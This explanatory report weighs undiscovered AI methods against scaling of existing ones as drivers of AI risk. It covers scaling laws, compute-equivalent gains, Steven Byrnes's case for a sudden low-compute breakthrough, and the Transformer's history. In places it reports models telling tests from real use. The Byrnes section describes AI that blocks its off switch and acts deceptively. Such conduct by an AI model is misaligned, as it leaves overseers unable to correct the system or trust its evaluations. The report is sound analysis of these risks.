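# Whether new AI techniques or the scaling of existing ones drive more of the risk from AI

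## What counts as a new technique, and how it could raise risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve because developers use more computing power to train and run them and because researchers find better methods. Both have been happening for more than a decade, and people who study the dangers of AI disagree about which adds more to the danger. Some worry more about a method nobody has found yet, while others worry more about companies running existing methods on ever larger collections of chips. A government that wanted to reduce the danger would act differently in the two cases, because it can't count new methods the way it can count data centres.

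*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. *Scaling* means improving a system with more compute, more data or more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) while keeping the method essentially the same. A *new technique* is a change in architecture, training method, data method or way of running a model that gives more capability from the same compute, or a capability that compute alone did not give. This broad definition includes new network designs, better filters for training text, and asking a model to work through a problem step by step.

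### How developers build a language model

Today's leading AI systems are built on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections when a prediction is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers train the network on an enormous body of text for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. They then adapt the base model to its uses through further training, usually called post-training. They may train it on worked examples, reward answers that people prefer, or reward answers that a program finds correct, such as solutions to mathematics problems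 or code that passes its tests.

Developers spend so much on pretraining because of scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's training compute C to its loss L, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. A common form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. Suppose α is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the removable part of the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts 11% of what remains. Progress of this kind is expensive but regular, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, note that the regularity has held over several orders of magnitude.

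The formula predicts loss, which is only loosely tied to what a model can do. A steady fall in prediction error may bring a sudden ability to write working code. The formula's constants are also specific to a particular method, so changing the method shifts the curve.

### Measuring a technique in units of compute

We can measure a technique by how far it moves the curve. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this measure the *compute-equivalent gain*. It is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model with the new technique, and C′ is the estimated compute the old method would need to reach the same performance.

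A method with a gain of 3 over a reference method, trained with 10^25 FLOP, matches the reference method trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Researchers call the larger figure the new method's *effective compute*, which is its actual training compute multiplied by its gain.

This unit is convenient, but it can mislead, partly because a technique's gain depends heavily on the task. Davidson and colleagues estimated that one round of further training on human preferences, which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT, had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and no gain on many other language tests. Combining techniques may also not give the product of their separate gains. When Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, combined improvements whose separate gains multiplied to 21.7, they measured a joint gain of 7.9. If a technique gives an ability that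 the old method would not reach at any size, there is no C′ to estimate, so the gain is undefined.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. A smaller model trained this way reaches a given level of capability with little compute, so its gain looks large. But Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the saving comes from a larger model that has already been trained. Distillation on its own does not carry anyone past the best existing system, so it affects who can have a capability much more than when that capability first exists.

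### Why the two sources are hard to separate

The contributions of compute and ideas to AI progress can't be cleanly separated, partly because the experiments that produce new ideas need compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which roughly 10% went to the final training runs of released models. The shares were about 23% and 12% at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the remaining spending went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

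Whether progress appears to come from new techniques or from scaling can depend on which compute is counted. Yafah Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5's final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's. If only that run is counted, all of the improvement came from technique. But they also projected that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion over the same period.

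New techniques do not always take such budgets to develop. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of two leading open model families had adopted. A quarter of them took negligible compute to develop, though some of these needed a lot of hardware to test. Among the rest, the compute used in the original experiments grew about 2.5 times a year. Barnett could count only published experiments, so the true amount of compute, including failed experiments, was higher.

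Some techniques help mainly at scale. An Epoch AI article on how fast algorithms can advance capabilities contrasts layer normalisation with multi-query attention. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, sped up the small networks of 2016, and developers still use it. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, did little for small models but became important as models grew. Ho suspects that training on human feedback, and the later training of models to reason, would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019. Ho also cites Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

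Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain as a function of compute rather than a fixed number. In a made-up example, a technique has a gain of 3 at 10^19 FLOP, and the gain grows by a factor of 1.26 with every tenfold increase in compute, reaching 12 at 10^25 FLOP. A developer who goes from the old method at 10^19 FLOP to the new one at 10^25 FLOP raises effective compute by a factor of 12 million. Scaling accounts for a factor of one million and the new technique for a factor of 3. The remaining factor of 4 needed both, and there is no arithmetical rule for assigning it to either.

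Whether a technique counts as new also depends on the starting date. The Transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all current LLMs, is a new technique if the count starts in 2016, but an existing one that companies scaled if it starts in 2020. Gundlach and colleagues show that the choice of reference algorithm matters too, since the same series of models can show exponential progress against one and none against another. A claim that "techniques" or "scaling" caused an advance therefore means little without a date and a reference method. The sensible convention is to count gains from enlarging a method already known at that date as scaling, and to credit part of the advance to both causes where the gain from a new technique grew with compute.

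### Four routes from a discovery to greater risk

The most obvious way for a discovery to raise risk is to make a dangerous capability arrive sooner. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a technique equivalent to a threefold increase in training compute saves log 3 / log 5 of a year, or about eight months of scaling. A technique equivalent to a thousandfold increase would save more than four years. This leaves less time for safety research, laws, and defences against the particular harm.

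A discovery can also raise risk with less warning. New chips take time to make and install, whereas a better method may run on chips that are already in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a small example in which models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, though one might have expected them to improve gradually with size. A new technique could similarly improve a model after its developer has tested and released it. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a capability level below the one that looks hazardous today.

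More people may also be able to reach the capability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because chips got cheaper and algorithms improved. They call the resulting wider access the *access effect*. But the same improvements also help whoever has the most compute, which they call the *performance effect*, so they expect large developers to encounter dangerous capabilities first and smaller ones to follow.

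How long other developers take to follow depends on the technique. If it helps as much on a few chips as on a hundred thousand, power spreads quickly to developers with little compute. If the gain grows with compute, the largest companies benefit most, and the discovery may widen their lead. Much of the disagreement about undiscovered methods is about which kind of technique to expect.

The last route to higher risk is that safety work done on the old method may not carry over to the new one. Developers now filter the pretraining text, reward good behaviour in further training and screen the finished model's outputs. A system that learned in some other way might have no stage at which they could do the first two. This is an inference from how present safeguards work, and it has less direct evidence than the other routes. Regulation offers a partial precedent. Recent systems gain much of their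 ability from extra computation when they are used, but *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate that computation, finds that every existing compute threshold counts training and none imposes a duty for running the model.

### The same routes for scaling, and why it is easier to watch

Scaling can do all of this too. Continued scaling brings capabilities sooner, and forecasts in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* allow for a 125-fold increase in the compute of the largest training runs by 2030. It can also produce unexpected abilities, because a scaling law for loss does not show which abilities will appear. More people gain access to these capabilities when chips become cheaper, or when a company publishes a model's parameters and others don't have to pay for training. Safety methods can also become less effective without any change in the basic way AI is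 built. The same report found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could let a dangerous capability go unnoticed.

Still, scaling is easier to detect than a new technique. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and such a site is hard to hide from its neighbours or its electricity supplier. Few companies can afford one. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of large compute users can address the most severe risks "at least for a time." Policymakers have made the same assumption in setting compute thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

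Such thresholds work only to the extent that compute predicts capability, and new techniques keep making it a weaker predictor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and extra computation at the time of use among the ways a capable model can stay under a training limit. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), which covers how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, regulating compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scaling is therefore easy to monitor partly because new techniques are discovered slowly.

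### The two positions

People who fear an undiscovered AI method believe that current methods are missing something. Sarma and colleagues call those who hold this belief "paradigm shift advocates". They think that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level) will need more than larger versions of current models. This belief can be reassuring if it suggests that AGI is some way off. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who holds it, said in 2024 that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade. The belief becomes alarming if many people are searching for the missing method at once, success could come suddenly, and the resulting system would need little hardware. The researcher Steven Byrnes defends a strong version of this view. If this view is right, people who monitor large data centres are looking in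 the wrong place. Nobody can run experiments on a method that does not exist, so supporters of the view have to rely on analogies and the record of past discoveries.

The other side thinks that known methods are enough. Sarma and colleagues call this group "scaling maximalists". They expect growing compute, with AI helping to do the research, to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s, and they treat better algorithms as incidental. Epoch AI likewise describes AI progress as "dominated by scale". Ho adds that many efficiency gains once credited to a stream of inventions may have come from scaling up a handful of them. On this view, the danger is close and comes from a few identifiable companies. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from further training and from extra computation when models are used. This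 is a problem for the view because, even if these methods count as a new kind of scaling, they first had to be discovered.

Four questions, asked of each case, can help to decide between them.

- **How large was the gain?** Where researchers have measured a compute-equivalent gain, the task and the amount of compute have to come with it.
- **How much compute did it need?** The cost of finding a technique and the cost of getting its full value can differ enormously. Only a technique that is cheap in the second sense puts a capability within reach of small groups.
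- **How fast did it spread?** The interval that matters runs from the first demonstration to the point where other developers could do the same, whether they copied the idea, distilled a model or worked it out alone.
- **What did it do to the risk?** A large gain need not be a dangerous one. It has to have brought a harmful capability forward, cut the warning, widened access or defeated a safeguard, and scaling might have done the same a few months later.

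## The argument for an undiscovered method that needs little compute

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) makes the fullest case for fearing a method nobody has found yet. Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects a small group to build a new kind of AI that goes from seeming irrelevant to *superintelligence* in at most two years. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden rise of this kind.) He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance see LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence, and he thinks they are wrong. His argument is a chain of premises, some of which he defends much better than others.

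### From the human cortex to one graphics card

The argument starts with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random. The algorithm's design has to fit in the genome, which is small. Yet people with this one kind of brain invented farming, science and rockets, none of which had any obvious connection to life on the African savannah. So a fairly simple algorithm exists that can work things out from scratch. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about how it works, but none has led to a useful simulation.

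Byrnes argues for this premise at length, and it is hard to deny that brains show what is possible. It is less clear how much the brain's algorithm differs from today's. One commenter on the post cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already discovered much of how the cortex works. The commenter also noted that several designs unlike the Transformer match it without doing much better, which might mean that most gains come from scale. Another commenter replied that the whole approach might have a common limit.

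The next premise is that LLMs lack this core and will never acquire it. Byrnes's test is to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He doesn't think LLMs will pass it with any amount of further training or supporting software, but he writes, "That's my belief, which I won't argue for here." In February 2026 he gave a reason. Over thousands of years, people built up language, science and an economy without anyone giving them training data. Byrnes doubts that millions of LLMs in a sealed box would do the same, because what they work out while running stays in a limited working memory and doesn't change their parameters. If they trained on their own conclusions, he expects they would lock in their mistakes. Nobody can run the sealed-box experiment, but it does clarify where Byrnes thinks the limit lies.

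Then comes the premise about compute, which matters most for the comparison with scaling. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a system as capable and as fast as a person, and could even train it from nothing. He doesn't defend this in the post either, and refers readers to an earlier essay. His other figure is a training run with 1,000 times less compute than developers were using for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so that would be 2 × 10^22. An Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so ten of them would need

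2 × 10^22 / (10 × 10^15) = 2 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 23 days. This roughly fits the "couple weeks" he expects. A strong gaming card would take around three years, so the one-card version needs even less compute than the thousandfold cut.

A commenter estimated that a human brain uses very roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a lifetime, which is 15 times Byrnes's figure, and said that this much compute cost about $200,000 in 2025. A small company could afford that. But if Byrnes's figure is 1,000 times too low, the new method needs as much compute as GPT-4 did, and only a well-funded developer could train it.

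Byrnes concludes that once people know the method, tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train a superintelligence. This conclusion follows fairly directly from the premise that the method needs little compute, and it has no separate support.

### The short last stretch

Byrnes thinks it would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the new method first doing anything impressive to superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLMs improve until they automate research, the same progress takes millions of person-years.

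Byrnes defends this premise, though he is unsure of much of it. LLMs became useful early because they gain a great deal of human knowledge by copying human text. A method that learns from scratch lacks that advantage, and people won't notice it until it can do something LLMs can't. Byrnes expects that by then its developers will have solved nearly every problem on the way to superintelligence. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but getting it far past every human took little more. Developers of the new method could then add more neurons, run the system faster and make copies of it. If they got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

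Byrnes says progress would be gradual only if something held the method back after it became impressive, and he can't see what would. His not seeing an obstacle is weak evidence, since nobody has seen the method. The long record of efficiency gains in LLMs might suggest that new methods take years to refine. In a note added to the post in July 2026, Byrnes answered that those gains come from LLMs' reliance on data and compute, and wouldn't apply to a brain-like system.

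### Why the number of searchers matters

The researchers who worry Byrnes most work on small models and publish their results openly. If such work needs only an ordinary budget, many groups can do it, and the field as a whole may be fairly likely to succeed even if each group is very unlikely to.

Suppose that 1,000 groups are searching, that each has a 0.02% chance of success in a given year, and that their chances are independent. These numbers are only an illustration. The chance that at least one group succeeds is

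1 − (1 − 0.0002)^1000 ≈ 18% a year.

The chance falls from 18.1% to 9.5% if half the groups stop, but only to 18.0% if the five largest stop. A rule that binds only the five largest AI companies would therefore barely reduce this danger.

Byrnes's own forecast is slower. In 2025 he guessed "probably 5 to 25 years". If the chance is the same every year and the median is 15 years, the yearly chance is about 4.5%, which leaves the proportions much the same.

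But the result depends heavily on the assumption that the groups are equal and independent. The table shows the yearly chance under other assumptions.

| Assumption | All 1,000 search | 500 small groups stop | Five largest stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, independent chances | 18.1% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| Five largest have 2% each, the rest 0.01% | 18.2% | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| Only the five largest can succeed, with 4% each | 18.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
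| 10% chance that the idea is within reach; if so, 0.2% each | 8.6% | 6.3% | 8.6% |

If success needs a large laboratory's compute, the third row applies and the policy conclusion reverses. Stopping five companies ends the search, and there is no benefit in stopping anyone else. In an in-between case, a small group has the idea but only a large company can make it work. Restricting the large companies would not prevent the discovery then, but it would delay the danger until hardware became cheap enough for others.

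In the last row, the groups' chances of success are linked because they all face the same obstacle, such as a missing fact about the brain. Over ten years, independent groups would together have an 86% chance of success. Groups that share the obstacle would have about 10%, and halving their number would barely change that. The number of groups can matter more when they learn from each other's publications. If each group's chance rises in proportion to the number of active groups, halving the number cuts the combined yearly chance from 18.1% to 4.9%.

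### If it exists, why has nobody found it?

One objection is that with so many people searching and so much money at stake, someone would have found a better method by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive late and all at once, but he offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentions causal inference, which confused researchers for decades before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. His main answer is the cortex's algorithm, which we know exists but which decades of well-funded work have not uncovered.

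Historians and sociologists have studied how often several people independently make the same discovery. In "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases, including calculus, by Newton and Leibniz, and natural selection, by Darwin and Wallace. They argued that inventions come when a culture has the necessary parts, more or less regardless of who is working on them. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 such cases, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. Merton thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science, and that many apparently solitary discoveries had also been pursued by other researchers, who gave up when they saw the result in print.

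A recent example from mathematics shows how close behind a rival can be. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution two months later. They could have learned from the earlier result, so this isn't a clean case of independent discovery.

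If AI follows this pattern, stopping any one group would gain little time. The same record can also help Byrnes answer the objection, because chance would produce roughly the same pattern. The historian Derek de Solla Price compared discoveries to 1,000 apples on a tree, with 1,000 blindfolded people each picking one at random. Several people reach for some of the apples, and about 37% are left untouched. Merton's ratio of triple to double discoveries fits an average of about 0.85 discoverers for each available discovery, which would leave some 43% with no discoverer at all. That figure is rough because the lists are incomplete, but simultaneous discovery is compatible with good ideas staying within reach but unfound for years.

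### Would a large company see it first?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a stronger version of the objection in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. Greenblatt accepts that a new paradigm may come, but argues that someone will have a worse version of the method before anyone has the complete one, and that this version will at first need an enormous amount of hardware to be useful. Greenblatt expects someone to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, using a much bigger cluster, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

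Byrnes could not identify what would hold the method back, but on this view it is low efficiency. An early version might need 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts, and closing that gap would take a lot of research. Even a simple method could need that much work. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern LLMs, but they took many years to develop. Go programs also took years to pass through the human range. Greenblatt estimates that AlphaZero's method needed 30 to 300 times more compute to get from the level of a skilled player to far beyond that of the best player.

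Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new method with what they already have. They could train a brain-like system on a huge amount of human text, which would make it useful sooner. Its arrival might then look like a bend in existing trends.

Byrnes replied that weaker versions will certainly exist, but they won't do anything LLMs can't until the work is nearly finished. He thinks imitation would hold such a system back, because a system trained to imitate learns to repeat a puzzling remark instead of asking what it means, as a person would. He compared LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which were decent players until a different approach overtook them. Greenblatt pointed out that in this comparison LLMs first do a substantial share of human work, and the newcomer then wins over a year or two with vast computing resources, not with the few chips a small group would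 have.

Another commenter argued that evolution can only keep changes that help at the time, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts, perhaps 20, that were each useful on their own, and AI built from the first few should already do something. A reader answered that someone who copies a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Both points seem right, the first if researchers rediscover the algorithm step by step and the second if they copy it from the brain.

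Greenblatt put the chance that a team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks at about 3%, assuming that no larger group has built powerful AI first and that nobody is deliberately holding back. Greenblatt gave about a 10% chance to a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI fully automates AI research, and thought people in AI safety somewhat underrated this possibility. Someone can therefore doubt the small-team scenario and still take a sudden discovery seriously. Greenblatt has the stronger argument about scale, because past methods mostly appeared in crude forms first, and the Transformer, the subject of the next section, became more valuable as companies made it larger. But a crude form gives warning only if someone recognises it.

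### Why it might be harder to make safe

Some readers told Byrnes that a new paradigm would be just another kind of machine learning. He objects to the word "just" because he expects this kind to need less compute to train and to be much harder to align, that is, to give aims that people would accept.

Byrnes thinks LLMs are fairly well behaved because they learned by imitation. In a given situation, an LLM does roughly what a person in its training text would have done next. A brain-like system would choose actions for their results, through planning and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If some plan gets a higher score by stopping a person from pressing the off switch, a good enough search will find that plan. Human brains work on similar principles, and Byrnes thinks most people avoid being ruthless because their brains also reward things like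 the approval of friends. He studies how those instincts work, hoping that developers could build something similar. Without such a breakthrough, he expects brain-like systems to be deceptive and indifferent to whether anyone lives. When an interviewer pressed him in February 2026 for the probability of doom, he said 90%.

If this is right, much of today's safety work would not transfer to the new systems. The safeguards that act during training are designed for a model built from human text. Developers would also learn less from tests, because a system that never stops learning might fail a dangerous task during testing and work out how to do it days later. Byrnes does not expect the new systems to help much either, because he thinks that once they were good enough to contribute to alignment research, they would find it easier to invent superintelligence.

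The two kinds of AI differ less sharply than this suggests, because developers already train LLMs with reinforcement learning. Byrnes argues that this still changes the parameters much less than pretraining does, but he also said in February that LLMs able to learn without limit would turn ruthless too. If so, LLM developers would face the same problem, and their work on it might well carry over to the other kind of AI. Greenblatt says that most of his research assumes only that developers can train the system and that progress isn't too sudden. Safety methods that depend on human text seem the most likely to fail after a change of paradigm, while methods that treat any powerful system as untrustworthy could still work if there were time to apply them.

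### LLMs and the Riemann hypothesis

Two further objections concern LLMs. The first is that they will reach superintelligence before any rival method makes much progress. Byrnes replied only that he didn't believe it. The second is that LLMs will discover the new method themselves, making it one more step in AI improving AI. Byrnes expected LLMs to help in the way that Google and programming libraries help, without becoming researchers themselves. He added that he wasn't sure he cared, since he worries about the world after the discovery.

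Byrnes had also used the Riemann hypothesis to explain how a valuable idea could stay hidden. This conjecture from 1859 concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Anyone who proved it would win $1 million and lasting fame, but as of 2025 nobody had. Byrnes suggested that the proof need not be intricate, since many proofs look elegant once found.

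On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof made with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

Part of this supports Byrnes's argument. The Riemann hypothesis went unproved for 167 years, but that didn't mean no proof existed, and the proof surprised nearly everyone. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the sudden-rise view, that only a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035.

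The way the proof was found fits Byrnes's picture less well. The proof was not simple. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and one number theorist said that the argument drew on most of the field's last 50 years. A short proof may still turn up. The result also followed partial successes. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a jump from 41.6% to 67.2% in the share of zeros known to obey the hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) mentions in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had since proved that every relevant zero lies within 3/8 of the predicted line. And the discovery came from a leading company, through what Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, calls "judicious and patient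 prompting" of an unreleased model. Byrnes had imagined a critic saying that billions of dollars of corporate money would surely have solved the problem, and had answered "Maybe! But not necessarily." Companies did spend billions on AI, which helped to solve it.

Of Byrnes's claims, the proof most weakens the one that LLMs will remain ordinary tools. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and people don't describe a search engine that way. Byrnes could fairly respond that an expert guided the work for months, that it built on existing mathematics, and that a computer could check the steps. A search for an unknown learning algorithm has no such check along the way. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expects the methods to work on anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI.

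Two weeks after the proof, Byrnes (2026) repeated in *My AGI safety research* that the cortex's learning algorithm is different from LLMs and more powerful, and said his main worry is the same one he has had since 2019.

Byrnes's premise that the method needs little compute is hard to reconcile with his view that a small group would discover it. If ten chips can train the new system in a few weeks, a company with 100,000 chips can test 10,000 candidate designs at once and have LLMs propose them. That would concentrate the chance of success in a few large companies, as in the second row of the table, where stopping the five largest halves the total. A small group would keep its chances only if half-finished designs showed no sign of promise, so that running more trials helped little. Byrnes believes they would show none, but Greenblatt expects them to be useful long before the method is complete.

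## The Transformer: a discovery whose value grew with scale

Nearly all of today's language models are Transformers, so the Transformer is an obvious case for studying the effect of a new method. Researchers can still train the design it replaced and compare the two, which makes it one of the few discoveries whose value has been measured at different amounts of compute. Inventing it took very little hardware, as Byrnes expects of the next breakthrough. But it became far more valuable as companies built larger versions, which is closer to what Greenblatt expects.

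### How an LSTM and a Transformer read text

Before 2017, the leading language models were mostly recurrent networks. The most successful kind was the *long short-term memory* network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. An LSTM reads one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and carries a fixed-size memory from each token to the next. Learned "gates" control how much of the old memory the network erases, how much of the new token it adds, and how much of the result it uses to predict what comes next.

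The fixed memory is one weakness. In "The keys that my sister left in the car yesterday are missing", the verb has to agree with a noun nine words earlier. The network has to retain the information about "keys" through every update in between, and each update can degrade it. LSTMs are also slow to train. The tutorial *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) explains that a recurrent network can't compute its state at one position until it has computed its state at every earlier position. A chip that could do thousands of calculations at once is therefore idle much of the time.

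A Transformer has no running memory of this kind. For each token it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it compares that token's query with the key of each token j that it may look at, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight(i, j) ∝ exp(q_i · k_j / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key lists. The network then averages the values using these weights. This step is called *attention*, and it lets the network connect "are" with "keys" directly, however many words lie between them. An ordinary small network called a feed-forward layer then processes each token separately, and the model repeats both steps many times.

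During training the network already has the whole text, so it can do this for every position at once. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long needs four times as many.

### Twelve hours on eight chips

Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) to improve machine translation. They trained their models on 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and 36 million English-French pairs, using a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. The smaller model took 12 hours to train and the larger took three and a half days.

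*LLM-e Guess* (Foley, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a University of Chicago study, puts the smaller model's training compute at 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP. The ten H100 chips in the previous section's example could do that in under six minutes at full speed. The figure leaves out failed experiments, but even with a hundred of them, the discovery would have taken little compute.

The Transformer's gain in compute efficiency was visible immediately. Foley and colleagues note that the best earlier English–French system had used 23 times as much compute as the smaller Transformer, and that the larger Transformer roughly matched a group of networks that had used 52 times as much. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of between 3-fold and 46-fold in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of more than 200 published results.

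Other developers copied the idea quickly because Google had published it. OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT, both Transformers, came out in 2018. The 2017 translation model did not seem dangerous. GPT-3, released in 2020, used roughly 100,000 times as much compute as that model and could write passable essays and simple code.

### Small parts with small gains

Ho and colleagues also estimated that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions that accounted for this reduction. They trained a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters with modern components, then replaced one component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

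| Modern component | What it does | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the numbers in the network within a steady range | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | Sets how far each parameter moves at each step | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Gives the network the order of the words | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation | Shapes the output of the feed-forward layers | 1.17 |
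| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Shrinks the adjustments as training goes on | under 1.05 |

These gains are small, and their combined effect was less than their product. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four components at once, to get something like the 2017 Transformer, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, not the 3.55 predicted by multiplying the separate results. The larger shortfall mentioned earlier, 7.9 instead of 21.7, was for the whole step from an LSTM to a modern Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues compare this kind of test to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in a Model T, so testing engines this way would overrate the modern one.

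They also surveyed the literature on inventions they hadn't tested, and found that these added less than another factor of 10. So at small scale, the known inventions explain a gain of less than 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

### Two curves with different slopes

Most of the missing factor appeared when Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, the LSTMs had up to about 20 million, and all of them learned from the same collection of web pages. For each design, the researchers fitted a scaling law of the form

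L(C) = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The exponent α came out at 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one.

The exponents look close together, but the difference compounds. To match a modern Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs an amount C′ for which

A_LSTM × C′^(−0.067) = A_Transformer × C^(−0.093)

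This makes C′ proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The compute-equivalent gain, C′/C, therefore grows as C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4. At a loss of 5.3, the gain was 7.9. The Transformer needs nearly 30 times as much compute to reach a loss of 4.4 as to reach 5.3, and the fitted curves give a gain of around 25 at that lower loss. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain from the Transformer was about 77 at the compute that notable models used in 2017.

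Years of refinement lowered the Transformer's curve by a small, roughly constant amount, leaving the old and new curves almost parallel. Nearly all of the change in slope came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer.

It isn't clear why the slopes differ. The Transformer's ability to process a whole text at once doesn't explain it, because that saves time and these figures count operations. The time saved would be an additional advantage. Recurrence probably isn't the cause either. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, which Hochreiter co-wrote, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared Transformers with the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can also train on many positions in parallel. They trained 672 models of up to 7 billion parameters. For the same compute, the xLSTM had the lower loss, and this held across almost five orders of magnitude of compute.

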